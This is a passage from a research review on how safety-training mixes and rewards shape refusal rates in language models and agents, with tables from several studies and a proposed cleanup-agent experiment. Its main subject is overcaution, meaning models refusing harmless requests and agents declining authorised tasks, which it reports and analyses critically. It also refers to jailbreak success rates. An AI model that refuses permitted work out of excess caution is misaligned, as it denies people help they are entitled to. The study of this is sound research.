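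Kim and colleagues used the same five mixes with two methods that learn from fixed answers: supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The share of harmful prompts made little difference to either. They found that supervised fine-tuning tended to overfit its training prompts, which may be why the mix had so little effect, as with Byrd and Lipton's image classifiers.

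Reflection's much larger model, Beam, also became more cautious during reinforcement learning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms during this stage, and answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Later training partly reversed both changes, lowering refusals by 4.4% and raising answers by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, we can work backwards from the released model's scores to approximate the levels at each stage.

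| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 86% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| After distillation (released model) | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Reflection saw the same rise and fall in earlier versions of Beam. It doesn't mention weighting individual episodes in its account of the safety environment, so the 5:1 ratio of harmful to harmless tasks is an obvious possible cause. But Reflection reports no run with a different ratio, and the other 95% of the training mix may also have changed how often the model refused.

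The pass-or-fail judge may also have contributed. It had access to the attacker's original request in jailbreaks and the unsafe action in tool-use tasks, while the model had to infer both. A disguised request could therefore look harmless to the model but count as harmful to the judge, an ambiguous case of the kind where the mix matters most.

In the distillation stage, the released model learned from two teachers, one trained for safety and the other for general capability. The capability teacher may account for some of the recovery in helpfulness, so the recovery doesn't show that the effect of the mix wears off by itself.

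Model size also matters. When Reflection enlarged an early safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and recipe, needless refusals fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while its score on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. The larger model was probably better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which would leave fewer ambiguous cases for the mix to influence.

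### Benign examples that resemble the hazards

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of adding harmless lookalikes to a set of hazards. They gave two Llama models 5,000 jailbreak prompts and sampled 64 answers to each prompt. They kept the prompts that succeeded only some of the time, which left 2,388 for the 8-billion-parameter model. They then fine-tuned the model on half of these, paired with safe answers it had generated earlier. One version used the half that had most often produced harmful answers, and another used a random half.

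Two more versions alternated the same jailbreaks with benign prompts written in the same style, such as elaborate role-play containing a harmless request. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Successful jailbreaks | Benign lookalikes refused | Plain benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
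| Random jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Adding lookalikes one for one cut refusals of plain benign prompts from 32–36% to 14–17%, while successful jailbreaks rose by 3.0 to 4.8 percentage points. On the 3-billion-parameter model, these refusals fell from 44–55% to 14–19%, and successful jailbreaks rose by 2.3 to 5.9 points.

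The mixed runs also had twice as many prompts, so Gupta and colleagues checked the effect of extra training by training control models on ordinary benign prompts alone. Doubling the number of these prompts lowered refusals of lookalikes only from 32.4% to 30.5%, so the content of the added examples probably mattered more than their number.

The two mixed versions had the same ratio and the same number of jailbreaks, yet one refused 49% of lookalikes and the other refused 30%. The choice of hazards can therefore change a model's caution even when k stays the same. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, which included easier jailbreaks, taught the model to make finer distinctions.

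How closely the benign examples resemble the hazards can matter far more than how many there are. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained to refuse harmful requests also learns to refuse requests that share their harmless wording. For example, a model trained to refuse help with a fake testimonial video may start refusing other requests about making videos. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. They compared training on 248 of the resulting benign examples with training on about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

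The table shows results for a Llama 3 model whose usual safety training had been removed. The first three rows give the percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Test | Before training | Supervised, general | Supervised, matched | Reinforcement learning, general | Reinforcement learning, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| School mathematics | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
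| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 25.3 |

The model with 22,000 benign examples refused far more than the model with fewer, so the overall number of benign examples did not determine caution. The reinforcement-learning results fit the theory especially well. With general examples, the model still did school mathematics and answered most general requests, but it refused nearly every harmless request that sounded harmful. The harmful training data had the most effect where harmful and harmless requests looked alike.

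Matched examples reduced the problem, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, against 17% before training, and it answered more of the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues write that supervised training with matched data brought refusals below their original level, but none of the figures in their table are below it. Some results are also hard to explain. For example, one model refused 96% of school mathematics problems after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a crude measure.

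Two further tests help isolate the cause. When the benign examples came from looser paraphrases of the harmful requests, refusals of general requests rose from 21% to 55%, and to 60% with still looser paraphrases. Xue and colleagues also compared training on harmful examples alone with training on both kinds, giving harmful examples a quarter of the weight of benign ones. Refusals of the rewritten requests fell from 100% in the first run to 71% in the second. This comparison does not test w alone, because the first run had no benign examples, so the data also changed.

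A developer may not need equal numbers of hazards and harmless lookalikes. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other political questions. They added 4,986 benign requests, each close in topic to a harmful one, to a mix with 32,405 harmful examples, so harmful examples still outnumbered the lookalikes by 6.5 to 1. On new pairs of requests, needless refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

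But that ratio overstates the weight on hazards. López-Ávila and colleagues trained the model to refuse harmful requests and penalised it for departing from its original behaviour on benign ones. They weighted the two losses by token count, so a long answer to a benign request could count for more than a short refusal. The effective w on a harmful example may have been well below 1.

In Kim and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, too, adding harmless prompts that sounded harmful reduced needless refusals without making the models less safe, even when harmful prompts made up 90% of the mix. For a cleanup agent, a few hundred examples of scratch directories that look live would probably help more than thousands of ordinary coding tasks.

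### When more refusals are worth it

Gupta and colleagues' results can show when extra refusals amount to over-caution. Suppose there are o harmful requests for every benign lookalike, and a harmful answer is C times as bad as a needless refusal. The average loss per lookalike is then

share of lookalikes refused + o × C × share of jailbreaks that succeed.

For models trained on the hardest jailbreaks, leaving out the lookalikes raises refusals by 34.8 percentage points and lowers successful jailbreaks by 3.0 points. The models trained with and without lookalikes are equally good when o × C is 34.8/3.0, or 11.6. The table applies the same calculation to every pair of models, at two rates of harmful requests. It ignores refusals of plain benign prompts.

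| Best choice | C, at 1 harmful request per 999 lookalikes | C, at 1 per 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Below 2,100 | Below 19 |
| Random jailbreaks and lookalikes | 2,100 to 6,800 | 19 to 61 |
| Hardest jailbreaks and lookalikes | 6,800 to 11,600 | 61 to 104 |
| Hardest jailbreaks only | Above 11,600 | Above 104 |

Refusing 84% of harmless elaborate role-play prompts could be justified if one in ten elaborate role-play prompts hides a request for help with serious violence, but even the original model may be the best choice if one in 1,000 hides a request for a rude joke. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how often such requests occur in deployment or how much harm each kind of error does, so their results can't settle which model is best.

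Refusals of plain benign prompts are much harder to defend. The original model refused only 4.5% of them, while the versions trained without lookalikes refused about a third. These prompts don't resemble jailbreaks, so refusing them prevents little harm. Training without any benign examples did nothing to preserve the distinction the model had learned.

### What happens with agents

The results for agents are more mixed. Agarwal and colleagues trained three open models on the same collection of safety tasks, then tested them on harmful tool-use tasks and benign versions of those tasks.

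| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before and after | Benign tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |

Phi-4 became less cautious and the other two models more cautious, so training on a collection designed around dangerous situations doesn't always raise caution. After training, all three models refused 87–89% of harmful tasks and 15–23% of benign ones. A common stopping threshold set by the training mix and reward would explain this pattern, since a model that starts above that level of caution should become less cautious. Three models are too few to establish this, and Agarwal and colleagues also taught the agents a new routine with an explicit safety check. The main text of their paper doesn't give the ratio of harmful to benign tasks, so readers can't calculate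 k from it.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the same tasks with two kinds of reward, one based on comparing pairs of attempts and the other on scoring each attempt separately. With pairwise comparisons, the agent refused 58% of tasks in which the user's prompt contained a malicious instruction, against 48% with separate scores. It also completed fewer benign tasks, 84% against 89%. The reward can therefore change how cautious an agent is while the task mix stays fixed, although this experiment changed the kind of reward, not the size of the penalty.

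The test in *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a stopping threshold. Each task has four versions with the same tools and workflow, which vary separately whether the task looks risky and whether it is allowed. The two difficult versions are an authorised task that looks risky and a forbidden task that looks routine. GPT-5.5 handled 99.5% of the forbidden tasks safely but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones.

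Those two rates can come from a low stopping threshold or from poor judgement about which tasks are allowed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people notice something from how readily they report it, can be used to tell these causes apart roughly. Suppose the evidence of danger follows one bell curve for authorised tasks and another, equally wide but centred on a higher value, for forbidden ones. The agent stops when the evidence passes a certain level. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, measures how well the agent distinguishes the tasks. The height of the forbidden curve divided by that of the authorised curve at the stopping level is the likelihood ratio at which the agent stops. Dividing 1 by that ratio gives the product of hazard odds and cost ratio for which the agent's threshold would be right.

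| Model | Forbidden tasks handled safely | Authorised tasks completed | Distance between curves | Implied hazard odds × cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% | 2.0 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% | 2.8 | 27 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 37.1% | 1.6 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 66.4% | 90.2% | 1.7 | 0.5 |

On this estimate, Kimi K3 is about as cautious as GPT-5.5 but completes twice as many authorised tasks because it is better at telling them from unauthorised ones. The two Qwen models make that distinction about equally well, but their implied values of k × w × r differ by a factor of 13, so removing the safety behaviour had much the same effect as dividing that product by 13.

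The last column is approximate because it counts every uncompleted task as a decision to stop, although agents also fail through lack of skill. It is also very sensitive to small changes in a rate close to 100%. If GPT-5.5 had handled 99.0% of the forbidden tasks safely, its product would be 13 instead of 24.

The software around the model can change these results without any change in training. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the authorised tasks in Codex and 36.6% in OpenClaw, another agent program, and handled about 99% of the forbidden tasks safely in both. Any comparison of training mixes therefore has to keep this software the same.

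Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model to rewrite an agent's reasoning before each action. Its training examples included unsafe decisions and needless refusals, which it was meant to correct, and good reasoning, which it was meant to leave unchanged. Across ten configurations, the model raised completion of authorised tasks by 18.2 percentage points on average and safe handling of forbidden ones by 5.4 points. For GPT-5.5, however, safety across all four versions of the tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The results suggest that a model trained to correct both kinds of mistake can reduce both, but Yang and colleagues didn't vary the proportions of the training examples or retrain the agents.

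### An experiment with known hazard rates

None of these seven studies varies enrichment and the penalty separately or tests models on cases that stay ambiguous at a known hazard rate. SAMPLR's driving experiments had known rates of ice but did not test for over-caution. A cleanup agent would allow a better-controlled test.

The researchers could create five groups of directories that the agent can recognise by their names and file dates. In deployment conditions, the share of live directories would be 0.2%, 0.8%, 3%, 10% and 40% across the five groups. The agent would be unable to tell by inspection which directories within a group are live. It would either delete a directory or ask. Eight agents would cover every combination of two enrichment factors, two reward ratios, and weights on or off.

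| k | r | Weights | k × w × r | Threshold | Groups in which the agent should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Off | 16 | 5.9% | 10%, 40% |
| 4 | 16 | Off | 64 | 1.5% | 3%, 10%, 40% |
| 16 | 4 | Off | 64 | 1.5% | 3%, 10%, 40% |
| 16 | 16 | Off | 256 | 0.4% | 0.8%, 3%, 10%, 40% |
| 4 | 4 | On | 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 16 | On | 16 | 5.9% | 10%, 40% |
| 16 | 4 | On | 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 16 | 16 | On | 16 | 5.9% | 10%, 40% |

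The second and third agents should ask about the same groups, so comparing them tests whether enrichment and the penalty are interchangeable. The fourth shows the harm from double-counting. If C is 16, asking about 1,000 directories in the 0.8% group wastes 992 questions, while deleting them all without asking does as much harm as 128 needless questions.

When the weights are on, agents with the same r have the same objective but see different numbers of hazards. Of 4,000 training directories from the 0.2% group, about 32 are live when k is 4 and about 124 when k is 16. If the agent that saw more hazards follows its threshold more closely, the extra examples have helped it learn without changing the penalty for harm.

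To preserve k, w and r, the researchers should leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, apply the weights to whole episodes and use new directories throughout. They should also repeat each run with different random seeds, because a difference between two single runs might be due to chance.

Researchers could then train the eight agents again with the division in place. The agents with r = 4 and r = 16 should behave alike, while those with different values of k should still differ when the weights are off. If the weighted agents ask as often as the unweighted ones in either set of runs, the importance weights are not restoring deployment frequencies in practice, even if the objective implies that they should.
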